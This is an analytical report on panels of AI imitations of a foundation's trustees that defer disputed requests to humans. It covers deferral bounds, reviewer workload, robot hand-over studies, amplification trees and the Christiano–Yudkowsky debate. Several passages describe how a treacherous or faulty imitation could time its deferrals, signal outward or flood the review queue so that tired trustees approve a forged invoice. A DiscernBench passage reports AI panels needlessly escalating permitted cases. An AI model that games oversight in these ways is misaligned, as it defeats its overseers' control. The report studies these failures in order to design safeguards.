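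Theorem 1 does not carry over, because people can still disagree after the system has learned everything about them. Suppose Ana pays 70 per cent of one kind of request and Ben pays 60 per cent, and both refuse the rest. With perfect models of both, the minimums are 0.6 for paying and 0.3 for refusing, so the panel acts 90 per cent of the time and defers the other 10 per cent, however many answers it has collected. In general, the probability of deferral cannot fall below 1 minus the overlap of the trustees' real policies as long as their true models remain in the top sets.

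Deferral above this floor fades if every trustee answers each deferred request. The panel defers at least as often as a pessimistic imitator of Ana alone would in the same situation, so the argument behind Theorem 1 still applies to the system's uncertainty about Ana and about each of the other trustees. Deferral above the floor is at most the sum of these uncertainties. If only one trustee answers each request, the system learns more slowly about the other two.

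The bound over a whole history weakens most. It depends on the product of (1 + θ) over all decisions, and with one person the factors approach 1 as the system asks less often. If θ never falls below 10 per cent, the product after t decisions is at least 1.1 to the power t, which is about 14,000 after 100 decisions. After 218 decisions it exceeds a billion, so the bound no longer limits the probability of an event that the cautious person would cause one time in a billion.

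The deterioration does not come only from a weak proof. Suppose Ana answers all the deferred requests in the example. The panel refuses 30 per cent of all requests on its own, and she refuses 30 per cent of the tenth that it defers, so 33 per cent are refused in total. If she decided everything, 30 per cent would be. Over 1,000 such requests, Ana alone would refuse 400 or more about one time in 100 billion. With the panel, there would be that many refusals about two times in a million. If 400 refusals would ruin the foundation's reputation, the extra three percentage points make that outcome about 200,000 times as likely.

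A weaker guarantee still holds for harm that a single action can cause. If Carla would pay forged invoices with a probability of at most one in a million in every situation, then over 10,000 decisions the chance that the panel itself pays any of them is at most 1 per cent, provided that her true model stays in the top set. This bound comes from adding up the risks of single decisions, so it holds even if θ does not fade. Like the bound for consensus sampling, it does not cover harm that builds up over many acceptable decisions.

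Consensus sampling can abstain less often if it tries several rounds, though this makes it somewhat less cautious. The pessimistic panel has no such setting. Raising α makes the panel discard models of a trustee more readily, but it does not change the floor, which depends only on how much the trustees themselves differ.

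## Handing the decision to a human, and the cost of paralysis

Because the trustees themselves disagree, the panel will keep deferring to a human even if the system imitates each trustee accurately. The foundation therefore needs a standing arrangement for disputed requests.

### Who answers, and what they see

Sending each dispute to one trustee at random takes the least work, but the inflated invoice from Ben's brother-in-law then has a one in three chance of reaching Ben. If all three trustees answer and the majority decides, Ana and Carla can outvote him, but this takes three times the work. The foundation could also use an outside reviewer, such as an auditor. It can hire more auditors as the work grows, while Ana can review only so many disputes. But an auditor's answer isn't evidence of what Ana would have done, so the system cannot use it to train her imitation.

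A trustee who learns that her own imitation would refuse may go along with it, and the system would then be learning from its own prediction. But if the predictions are hidden, a reviewer with two minutes to spare may never look at the strange bank details that only Carla's imitation reacted to. One compromise is to show the trustee only the request, record her answer as training data, and then show her the predictions and let her change her mind before making the final decision.

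The trustees give these answers only when the imitations disagree, so they never correct a copying error that all three imitations make. The foundation can catch some of these errors by also sending the trustees a random sample of the requests on which the imitations agree. If the imitations agree on 900 requests an hour, a 1 per cent sample gives the trustees nine more requests an hour to answer.

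### The load on the trustees

Suppose the panel handles 1,000 requests an hour and defers 10 per cent of them, and each dispute takes two minutes to settle. That makes 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to fully occupy three and a third people. Three trustees can clear 90 disputes an hour, so the queue grows by ten an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. If all three have to answer every dispute, they clear only 30 an hour, and the queue reaches 560 by the end of the day.

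Faster computers speed up the imitations but not the trustees. At 10,000 requests an hour, deferring the same 10 per cent would occupy 33 people. To stay within the 90 disputes an hour that three people can clear, the panel would have to defer less than 1 per cent. More data may not reduce deferrals that far, because the imitations will still disagree where the trustees themselves do. The thousand watchers that Michael Cohen thought might be enough to prevent a dangerous AI would have the same problem. If each watcher made one decision a minute and deferred 1 per cent of them, the deferrals would occupy 20 people, or 20,000 if the watchers ran a thousand times faster.

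An operator who insists on a human answer to every dispute therefore has to limit the panel to the number of disputes its reviewers can handle. With 90 reviews an hour and 10 per cent of requests deferred, the limit is 900 requests an hour. That is still five times as many as three trustees could decide by themselves at one a minute each, so the panel is worth having, but it is far slower than the speeds that made imitations attractive.

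The system has to do something while it waits for a human to answer. For a payment, the natural choice is to hold it, but holding has consequences too. A shelter whose boiler breaks in January may not be able to wait for the queue to clear. A car that defers to a human on a motorway cannot hold, because stopping there may be the most dangerous thing it could do. The foundation should therefore vet what the system does while waiting as carefully as its other actions, and set a different waiting action for urgent cases.

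### Robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers have tested this kind of hand-over for years, using several imitations of one expert. They build on DAgger, a method in which the expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached, and the learner retrains with those examples added to its data. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained several networks on the same expert and handed control back to the expert when the networks' proposed actions varied too much.

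Their first task was to balance a simulated pendulum, with a control formula as the expert. An ensemble of ten networks learned over six rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 30 times. With the variance rule, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover. A rule that let the learner act whenever its action was close to the expert's produced failures at both settings they tried. It gave the learner control in unfamiliar regions where its action matched the expert's by chance. In a second task, controlling a simulated running robot, the variance rule again produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training.

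The variance rule assumes that unfamiliar situations are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues note that this fails where an expert often has to pass close to danger, because the networks have been trained on many examples of those situations and therefore agree. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added a second test, which estimates the chance that the robot will fail from its current position. The operator chooses how often the robot should ask for help, here 1 per cent of time steps. The robot then asks for help when either the novelty or the risk of its situation is higher than in 99 per cent of the situations it has already visited.

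The main task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg in simulation. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for plain behaviour cloning and 57 when a human had watched throughout training and chosen when to step in. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts and asked for help an average of 1.35 times per attempt. A version that relied only on disagreement among the networks succeeded in 49 of 100 attempts without help and 18 of 20 with it. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, the full method succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and all 15 with it, asking an average of 0.4 times per attempt.

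Hoque and colleagues also had ten people look after three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game. Two older methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, request help when the robot's action is predicted to differ from the human's.

| Method | Hand-overs | Rings placed | Card pairs found | Average idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
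| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| Human watches and decides | 10.6 | 5.1 | | |

Fewer interruptions helped with both the robots and the card game, and people who had to watch all three robots did no better than with LazyDAgger. The study was small, but it suggests that the number of interruptions matters as well as the total time. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as C × (L + I), where C is the number of hand-overs, L is the time lost in switching and I is the number of actions the human takes each time. In training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger handed over 0.88 times per attempt and needed 43.6 human actions, while SafeDAgger handed over 3.89 times and needed 19.8. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden only if a switch takes more than about eight time steps. Each interruption disrupts the trustees' other work, so it would make sense for them to review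 disputes together once an hour, except for urgent ones.

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) criticise the use of variance itself. They describe a simulated drive in which the car in front suddenly turned. The networks agreed, so a fixed variance threshold did not trigger a request for help, although the controlled car was heading for a safety violation. Later, the threshold triggered a request on a curve that the car could already handle.

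Their alternative trains a function to predict when the expert would step in. The function learns a score of −1 for the expert's own actions and +1 for learner actions that differ clearly from them, so the scores fall as the learner improves. The researchers gave each method at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time, then tested the learners without the expert.

| Rule for asking | Driving: success | Driving: expert's share of training steps | Maze: success | Maze: expert's share of training steps |
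|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (EnsembleDAgger) | 60% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| Learned rule | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |
| The expert itself | 84% | | 78% | |

In the driving task, the learned rule took slightly more of the expert's attention than ThriftyDAgger did, so its advantage there came from better-timed requests for help. The experts were trained networks that answered at once and never tired. Cai and colleagues ran no tests with real people and assumed the expert is always right.

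In all of these experiments the imitations copy one expert, so their disagreement reflects poor copying and should fade with practice. Some of the foundation's disputes will last, because its imitations copy different people. The problem with familiar dangers still applies to its panel, since all three imitations can agree on a request that looks routine but is of a kind that has often gone wrong. It would be sensible to send such requests to a trustee even when the imitations agree.

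### A faulty part that picks its moment

If disagreement calls in a human, a faulty component can call one in by disagreeing. A critic of the pessimistic imitator raised this problem in an exchange with Michael Cohen. A treacherous model among the plausible ones could call the person at the worst time, such as just before a car needs a difficult manoeuvre, or use its requests to communicate with the outside world.

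Cohen replied that the treacherous model gains nothing by choosing the moment. Suppose 99 models correctly predict what Ben would do. If the hundredth makes the same prediction, the system does what Ben would do, and if it predicts something else, the system asks Ben, who does the same thing. If Ben would decide badly at that moment, the accurate models predict his bad decision and the system makes it without calling him. The critic pointed out that a driver who is sipping a drink when called will do worse than one who has been driving all along. Cohen suggested warning the driver a few steps ahead and keeping a small team on standby in simulators to cover many cars.

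Cohen argued that a model can send only one signal, because it drops out of the plausible set once it dissents wrongly. A request at step 469,712 carries about 20 bits, and he could not see how anyone could use those to end the world. He also offered to add random requests at a rate of one in a million. The critic still held that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel. Cohen thought this attitude was reasonable for choosing what to research, but not for estimating probabilities.

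The claim that a model gets only one signal is too strong when the person acts partly at random. Suppose Carla pays 70 per cent of borderline requests and a treacherous model predicts 60 per cent. The treacherous model and the true model overlap by 0.9, so the system asks her 10 per cent of the time. Each answer lowers the treacherous model's weight relative to the true model by only about 2 per cent on average. The treacherous model could make the system ask Carla roughly a hundred times before that relative weight fell to a tenth of its starting value.

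Cohen's reply also covers competing models of one person, whereas a panel imitates several people. The system does not drop Ben's imitation for disagreeing with Ana's, because the foundation wants to hear about such differences. A faulty imitation of Ben could therefore dissent any number of times. It could fill the queue on the afternoon when a forged invoice arrives, so that tired trustees approve the invoice. The foundation can limit this by comparing the imitation's answers with Ben's own and suspending the imitation if it often objects to requests that he would pay.

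### When every member holds a veto

A panel that requires unanimity will block good actions even if every member is sensible and unbiased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) first analyses the opposite situation, in which any one of several people can take an action alone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each acts if their own estimate of the action's value is above zero. The estimates contain independent random errors, and the most optimistic person decides, so the group acts too often. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly acting, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent.

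They then point out that a veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. In the Norse myth they cite, the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. If a grant's true value is +1, each imitation has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it. A panel of three blocks it 40 per cent of the time, and a panel of ten blocks it 82 per cent of the time.

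One remedy is for each member to take into account that their vote matters only when everyone else disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds a rational person should use, assuming that true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people can each act alone, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. For vetoes the sign changes, so each of four members should refuse only if their estimate is below −1. The panel would then block the good grant 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

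This leniency lets more bad grants through. A grant with a value of −1 gets past four ordinary vetoes about six times in 10,000, and past four lenient ones about six times in 100. The calculation gives equal weight to a missed benefit and a harm of the same size, which is reasonable for most grants but not for those that could lead to disaster.

The imitations won't make this adjustment by themselves either. The foundation trained them on decisions that each trustee made alone, so Ana's imitation refuses whatever Ana alone would refuse. Any correction has to come from the consensus rule. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a majority vote as one candidate, without committing themselves to it. A majority vote follows the middle estimate and so resists outliers. Imitations can vote with almost none of the time and coordination that people need, but a lower threshold also lets more bad actions through.

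In the proposal, a veto sends the request to a human, who can still approve it. At first, then, the curse only makes more work for the foundation. Applicants lose grants because of it only when the queue is too long for anyone to reach their requests.

In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) measured needless deferral in language models. They drew 600 scenarios from accident reports and similar records, and worded the request in each scenario four ways. A model had to comply, refuse or escalate to a higher authority. Eight models, each working alone, escalated on average 3.8 per cent of the cases they should have settled themselves. When three copies of a model looked separately for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and a fourth made the final decision, that figure rose to 28.3 per cent and overall accuracy fell from 59 to 55 per cent.

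The panel made fewer errors other than needless escalation. Needless escalation accounts for about 3 of the single model's 41 percentage points of error and about 19 of the panel's 45. The remaining errors, which include missed escalations, make up about 38 points for the single model and about 25 for the panel. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to escalate one needlessly.

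Much of the increase came from how the final model treated a lone objection. One model, Mistral-Small-24B, followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8 per cent of the time and a lone recommendation to comply 0.2 per cent of the time. For most models, a majority vote of the three specialists led to needless escalation less often. The design encouraged caution because all three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply. The models were also mostly small or old, and they were not imitations of anyone. Still, a trustee who sees that one imitation objected might also give the objection too much weight, which is another reason for her to record her own answer first.

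### Community Notes

The social network X applies a similar rule on a very large scale in Community Notes, where users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), a note appears under the post only if it gets support that the raters' partisan leanings do not predict, however many positive ratings it has. In practice, it needs support from people who usually disagree with each other.

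Most notes never reach the status needed for publication. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tracked notes by people and by language models, and found that 240 of the 1,332 human notes (18 per cent) and 211 of the 1,614 AI notes (13 per cent) reached it. Among about 30,000 notes on health topics, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9 per cent never left the initial status, "Needs More Ratings". Yet according to *Fact-check?* (2026), 67.1 per cent of all ratings on notes written in 2026 to flag a misleading post were "Helpful". This shows how much approval a note can collect without being published, though it does not mean that two thirds of notes are good, because notes with many ratings count for more in that figure.

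The notes that do appear are often late. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while a post gets half of its reposts in about 6.25 hours on average. If reposting declines at a steady rate, about 87 per cent of reposts have happened by the time the note appears. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found before the American midterm elections of November 2026 that 93.1 per cent of the false election claims it checked had no note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

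Disagreement is only part of the cause. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) shows that X's scoring pulls notes with few ratings towards zero, so a good note can fail because too few people have looked at it. A rule that compares each note with notes X has already published would add 35,945 notes of about the same quality as those that only X's present rule publishes. The foundation's panel would not have this problem, because its imitations all vote at once, but its human reviewers might. Arora and colleagues report that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes grew by a factor of 1.59 while ratings stayed about the same, so ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. They expect AI-written notes to make this worse.

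Community Notes also differs from the proposal in that no reviewer takes over when raters fail to agree, and the post stays up without a note. The foundation would be in the same position if it let disputes expire in the queue.

### Keeping the panel moving

The most direct remedy is to require more agreement when more is at stake. Suppose a review costs the foundation 2 euros in a trustee's time. If a wrong payment loses the whole sum, a 50-euro travel claim is worth reviewing only if the chance of error is above 4 per cent, while a 10,000-euro grant is worth reviewing above one in 5,000. Most small claims would then go through on a majority vote, leaving the trustees time for the large ones. But a forger who works out the rule can send two hundred 50-euro claims instead of one for 10,000, so the foundation would need to count related claims together. The imitations' probabilities would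 also have to be accurate at one in 5,000, which is hard to check.

It also helps to start with steps that the foundation can reverse. When the imitations split over a grant, the system could reserve the money or pay a first instalment while the request is pending. Community Notes works similarly. X keeps collecting ratings after a note appears and, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes, removes the note if it loses its status. But a step is reversible only if the people it affects can also go back. People have already read a note that X later removes, and a theatre that has used a first instalment to hire actors cannot easily let them go.

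A fixed budget of requests, as in ThriftyDAgger, guarantees that the trustees can keep up. If they can handle 90 disputes an hour, the system sends them the 90 with the least agreement or the most money at stake. Paying the rest automatically would let a wave of fraud through even though the panel had detected it, while holding them would bring back the queue, although with the worst cases first. A faulty imitation could also use up the budget by dissenting often, so the foundation should cap the number of requests that any one imitation can cause by being the only one to dissent, and hold the excess.

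Finally, the trustees could settle a recurring question once. If they decide what to do about travel claims without receipts, the system can apply the ruling to every later claim of that kind instead of raising the dispute again. Arora and colleagues tested this idea on Community Notes by searching Bluesky for posts that repeated claims X's users had already addressed in notes. Of 340 claims, 140 appeared on Bluesky at least once, and 48 per cent of the matching posts appeared after the note was ready, so it could have been attached immediately. But when the researchers ran their matching system on new posts, only 72.6 per cent of its English-language matches were right. In one kind of error, the system attached a correction about a named celebrity to a post that mentioned only "that guy". A foundation that reused its rulings with the same accuracy would misapply more than one in four, and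 nobody would review those mistakes because no imitation would have disagreed.

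## Letting the imitations consult one another

So far each imitation has worked alone, on requests that a trustee could decide in a minute. Suppose the foundation has to decide whether to give two million euros to a new hospice. An imitation of what Ana would say after one minute will answer badly, because Ana would answer badly in that time. Amplification tries to get a better answer from the same imitation by letting it split the question, give the parts to further imitations and combine their answers.

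### How amplification works

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained the idea with the example of choosing where to go on holiday. If you had endless copies of yourself, one could look up flight prices, another climates, and a third travel restrictions, and you would decide once they had reported back. Since nobody has such copies, a developer trains a model to imitate you doing small tasks like these, and you give the tasks to the model.

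*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method. With Ana as the person, the method repeats four steps.

1. Ana receives a question and asks the current model several smaller ones.
2. She combines the model's answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The developers train the model to give that final answer directly.
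4. The improved model answers Ana's smaller questions in the next round.

At first the model answers at random, so Ana does all the work and the model learns to answer the questions she can answer unaided. She can then leave those to the model and answer slightly harder ones, which the model also learns to answer. The third step is called distillation because it compresses a slow consultation into one fast model. To save Ana's time, a separate model learns to split questions and combine answers as she does, and from then on the imitations consult one another.

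If every question splits into five parts for three levels below the original question, one call to the final model replaces 156 small pieces of work (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). Christiano and colleagues hope to end up with something like an exponentially large team of copies of one person.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program split up the puzzles instead of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a puzzle, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of solved puzzles. But they say these experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems, and the hospice case is such a problem.

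### A separate tree for each person

The consultation forms a tree, with the hospice question at the top and its smallest parts at the bottom. The foundation could build one tree entirely from imitations of Ana, one from imitations of Ben and one from imitations of Carla, and compare only the three final answers. The single-person tree is Christiano's idea, and this report adds the comparison between several people's trees.

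Suppose Ben's brother-in-law's firm is one of the builders bidding for the hospice. Every imitation in Ben's tree shares his bias toward the firm, so when one of them certifies an inflated quote as fair, the others accept it. Ana's and Carla's trees should reject the quote, and the dispute then goes to a trustee. This works only if the final answers include the choice of builder. If the panel compares only "fund" and "do not fund", all three trees may return "fund", and the foundation could then hire the builder in Ben's plan without noticing the dispute.

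Copying errors are a bigger problem, because they build up inside each tree. Suppose the hospice question has 100 parts, an imitation gets each part wrong 1 per cent of the time, and any wrong part spoils the final answer. A tree then answers correctly only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). All three trees are right 5 per cent of the time, and at least two are right 30 per cent of the time, so the trees will disagree far more often than the trustees would.

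Each question leads to at most one deferral, but that deferral gives the trustee a lot of work. She receives a question that the foundation amplified because it was too hard for her, along with three large trees of reasoning about it. To settle it, she has to find where the trees diverge, and they may not have split the question into the same parts.

### One tree shared among several people

Another possibility is to divide a single tree among imitations of different people. Carla's imitation checks the accounts, Ana's looks at the need for beds, and so on. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), by the early AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers such trees built from 100 vetted people and from millions. He thinks finding even 100 people who are trustworthy enough is a very large demand.

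The shared tree can give each part to whoever is best at it, but it provides no check, since only one imitation sees each part. If the foundation assigns parts at random, the builder's quote goes to Ben's imitation one time in three. The imitation above it then receives the answer "the quote is fair" and has no reason to doubt it. A panel voting on the quote would outvote Ben's imitation every time.

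Adding more people doesn't help much. If one of 100 vetted people is corrupt and 100 parts are assigned at random, the corrupt person's imitation gets at least one part 63 per cent of the time. No disagreement arises, so the system never defers, and the trustees may take that as a good sign. The foundation could run the tree three times and rotate the parts so that every imitation handles every part once, but then it might as well compare the answers part by part.

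### Comparing at every step

In the remaining arrangement, all three imitations answer each part separately, and an answer goes up the tree only if they agree on it. Using imitations of different people in this way is also this report's own idea, although Christiano has proposed voting among copies of one agent, which he calls reliability amplification.

This catches Ben's favouritism at the step where it enters. His imitation rates the quote as fair and the other two do not, so a trustee receives a question about that one quote, which she can settle in a couple of minutes. But disagreement on any part leads to a deferral. The table shows how often a question gets through without one, assuming that disagreements on different parts are independent.

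| Chance of deferral per part | 10 parts | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 10% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | practically never |

In practice disagreements will cluster on hard questions, so more of the easy ones will finish without a deferral than the table suggests. Clustering doesn't change the average load, which at a 1 per cent disagreement rate is one deferral per 100-part question. Three trustees who clear 90 disputes an hour could support 90 questions an hour at that rate. If they answered every part themselves at one a minute, they would finish fewer than two questions an hour. At a 10 per cent disagreement rate they could support only nine an hour, and a question could wait in the queue several times if its later parts depend on earlier ones.

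Comparing early also stops copying errors from building up. With the same 1 per cent error rate and a rule that two imitations out of three must agree, the imitations settle on the right answer to a given part 99.97 per cent of the time, and to all 100 parts 97 per cent of the time. Comparing the separate trees at the top by the same rule gave the right answer only 30 per cent of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting among copies of a single model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini proposed one move, given only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept sampling answers for each move until one was three votes ahead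 of every other, and it finished the puzzle without an error.

If the right answer has probability p and there is one rival, the right answer is first to lead by k votes with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, so a task of a million steps would be completed without error about a third of the time. With k = 4, it would be completed without error 99 per cent of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains practical for long tasks.

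The same formula shows when voting fails. If a particular wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 at some step, voting until one answer leads by three picks the wrong one 77 per cent of the time, and requiring a longer lead picks it more often. Meyerson and colleagues had few such steps. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. But when they accepted very long or badly formatted answers in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong at more steps than independent errors would explain. Discarding those answers reduced the problem, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

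Voting works less well for the hospice than for the puzzle, because each move in the puzzle had one correct answer, while Ana and Carla may reasonably disagree about how many beds a town needs. The foundation also cannot keep drawing votes until one side leads, because another draw from Carla's imitation gives Carla's opinion again, with whatever randomness she has, and not a new person's judgement.

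The way a question is split into parts needs a check too. Ben's imitation could do the most damage by leaving out the question about the builder, because the others would have no answer to dispute. In separate trees, Ana's imitation would probably ask it anyway. In a tree with a common list of parts, the simplest protection is to let every imitation add parts but not remove them, though this makes the lists longer and leads to more deferrals.

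Distillation also removes the intermediate steps that could be compared. The distilled model answers in one step, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally not follow the steps of the tree that trained it. If the foundation distils the three trees separately, it can still compare the three models' final answers. If it distils the panel's agreed answers into one model, the resulting system is fast but includes no comparison, so any error in copying those answers goes unchecked.

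### Christiano's mixed crowd

All of these arrangements assume that most of the people are good and most of the copies are sound. Christiano makes a much weaker assumption in *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, an undated page on the website Arbital. He supposes that he has ten programs, each about as capable as a person, and suspects that at least one or two will be helpful, though the others may be malicious. He wants to get useful work from the combination without knowing which are which.

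Each agent runs slowly in its own environment and starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on more computing power. At any time it may propose an action and claim that Christiano would approve of it. The action could be an instruction to a robot, a message to him or a change to the system's rules. The agent also estimates how much he would be willing to pay for the time it spent thinking up the action.

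Any other agent can challenge the action or the price. The challenger and the proposer then argue, and Christiano decides who is right. If nobody challenges successfully, the system carries out the action and pays the proposer. If a challenge succeeds, the system drops the action and pays the challenger at the proposer's expense. The agents can win or lose many more points during the argument.

Everything depends on the arguments between the agents. These may be extremely frequent and complicated, and the agents may be very clever, but Christiano wants to spend almost no time on them. He suggests that the agents bet points on what he would believe if he heard them out. He would then listen mainly to the arguments where the bets differ a lot.

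Christiano called the proposal very rough and did not know whether it would work. He guessed that it works if and only if the arguments do, in which case malicious agents that try to obstruct the helpful ones should lose points to them. He admitted that many details were missing, but hoped the system could repair itself, since an honest agent that noticed a flaw could propose a fix if its starting budget was large enough for it to convince him.

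He also considered why one wouldn't just find out which agents want to help and discard the rest. The arguments might be good enough for that, but the question could be especially hard, and perhaps no agent is reliably helpful in every context. A way of getting helpful behaviour from a mixed group might also be applied repeatedly to turn slightly helpful agents into very helpful ones. He thought the scheme could extend to agents that care only about points, though these might collude, and to humans, once someone has found out whether the arguments work with people.

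A panel acts when its imitations have each arrived at the same answer, whereas the mixed crowd acts when nobody objects, so one honest and alert agent is enough to hold up a bad action. The most useful element for the foundation is that each challenge uses up points. A faulty imitation of Ben that objected to everything would run out of points instead of filling the trustees' queue. But Carla's imitation would also have to convince a trustee, who has two minutes, that the bank details are suspicious, and the agents on the other side may argue better.

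### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Like Cohen and Hutter, Yudkowsky finds the idea of imitating decent people attractive. He starts to have doubts when the copies are inexact and someone assembles them into a large tree. Christiano replies in the same text and accepts most of the difficulties as real.

Combining good agents does not guarantee a good system. Yudkowsky imagines a bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the overall plan. If none of them understands what the system is computing, they cannot apply their decency to it. Christiano answered that he does not assume a system will automatically be good because its parts are. In his view, systems go wrong when some process inside them optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one,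 and repeat.

The objection applies to comparing the imitations at every step as much as to Christiano's own trees. If the imitations of Ana, Ben and Carla agree on each of 100 parts, but the harm lies in how the parts fit together, comparing their answers part by part will not reveal it. The imitations at the top see the combined answer, but only as a summary of work they did not do.

Yudkowsky also asks how quickly safety declines as the copies become less exact. He would trust an imitation not to hide anything harmful in its work if he knew for certain that it was just Christiano with five fewer IQ points. He would not trust it if he knew only that people cannot tell it from a human, because it could do anything that people cannot detect. He also believes that copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a program that plays Go enough like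 the old master Shusaku to fool a scholar than to build one that beats Shusaku.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is not plausible and said he was not counting on it. He expected his imitations to make many mistakes. He planned to have a smarter overseer examine each agent's reasoning, and to look for the situations where an agent would behave worst, so that the remaining mistakes would make the system less capable without making it harmful.

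The tree makes inexact copying worse because distillation makes copies of copies. The first model imitates Ana. The next imitates Ana consulting the first model, so it copies the first model's errors and adds new ones. Yudkowsky said he would take a practical interest in the scheme only if, among other conditions, the imitations and the imitations of amplified imitations reliably preserved the person's goodness.

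Yudkowsky's most quantitative objection is to comparing predictors. As he understood an earlier version of Christiano's plan, developers would train a million varied predictors of the same human behaviour, so that at least one was faithful. Much like the pessimistic imitator, the system would ask a real human when the predictions diverged and discard the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky supposes that the tree sends a quadrillion messages and that corrupting a billion of them is enough to control the result. A treacherous predictor then needs to misplace only one millionth of its probability.

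Each check against a human therefore gives almost no evidence. A million checks reduce the odds of the treacherous predictor by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million reduce them a thousandfold. Each check takes a day of someone's thinking, so seven million would take about 19,000 years of work. Yudkowsky doubles the figure because, among a million predictors, some will gain an early lead through lucky bets. Christiano's best guess was that better mathematics could reduce the requirement to a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor, but by then he had become pessimistic about large ensembles for other reasons. He also agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one was almost hopeless.

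A panel of three imitations costs about three times as much as one, which is within that limit. It also avoids part of the problem. Yudkowsky's calculation is about identifying a bad predictor by testing it against people. If Ben's imitation corrupts one answer in a million, the foundation would need an enormous sample to discover this by comparing its answers with Ben's, but Ana's and Carla's imitations can contradict the corrupt answer on the day it appears. As with the letters to grant applicants, this works only if the answers are short enough to compare.

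### Whether discussion keeps disagreement alive

In all of these trees the imitations see one another's answers, and in the mixed crowd they also argue. If discussion removes their differences, the panel no longer works as a safety check. Researchers have used language models that stand in for real people to test whether this happens.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used records of people solving a logic puzzle in small groups by text chat. The puzzle shows four cards, each with a letter or number, and asks which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. Most people get it wrong at first. Shao replayed 100 of the groups with one DeepSeek V4-Flash agent per participant, giving each agent that person's answer from before the discussion.

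In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the humans ended in full agreement 51 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the agents in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode. Shao made this comparison after seeing the results, because silent participants had made the human groups look more divided than they were. A comparison based on the answers people submitted gave almost the same gaps.

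The agents agreed even when they had not found the right answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99 per cent of all groups in the reasoning mode reached full agreement, and 74 per cent of all groups in that mode agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, 12 per cent had agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also ran the original puzzle without letting the agents see one another's messages. This version comes closest to the foundation's choice between separate and joint judgement.

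| | Agree, right answer | Agree, wrong answer | Share of agreements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, messages hidden | 26% | 5% | 85% |
| Chat mode, messages visible | 55% | 32% | 63% |
| Reasoning mode, messages hidden | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| Reasoning mode, messages visible | 88% | 12% | 88% |

In chat mode, discussion nearly tripled how often the agents agreed but made their agreement less reliable. A foundation that acted whenever the agents agreed would act wrongly on 5 per cent of questions if they judged separately and on 32 per cent if they talked first. In reasoning mode, the agents could mostly solve this puzzle on their own, and discussion only led them to agree on more wrong answers.

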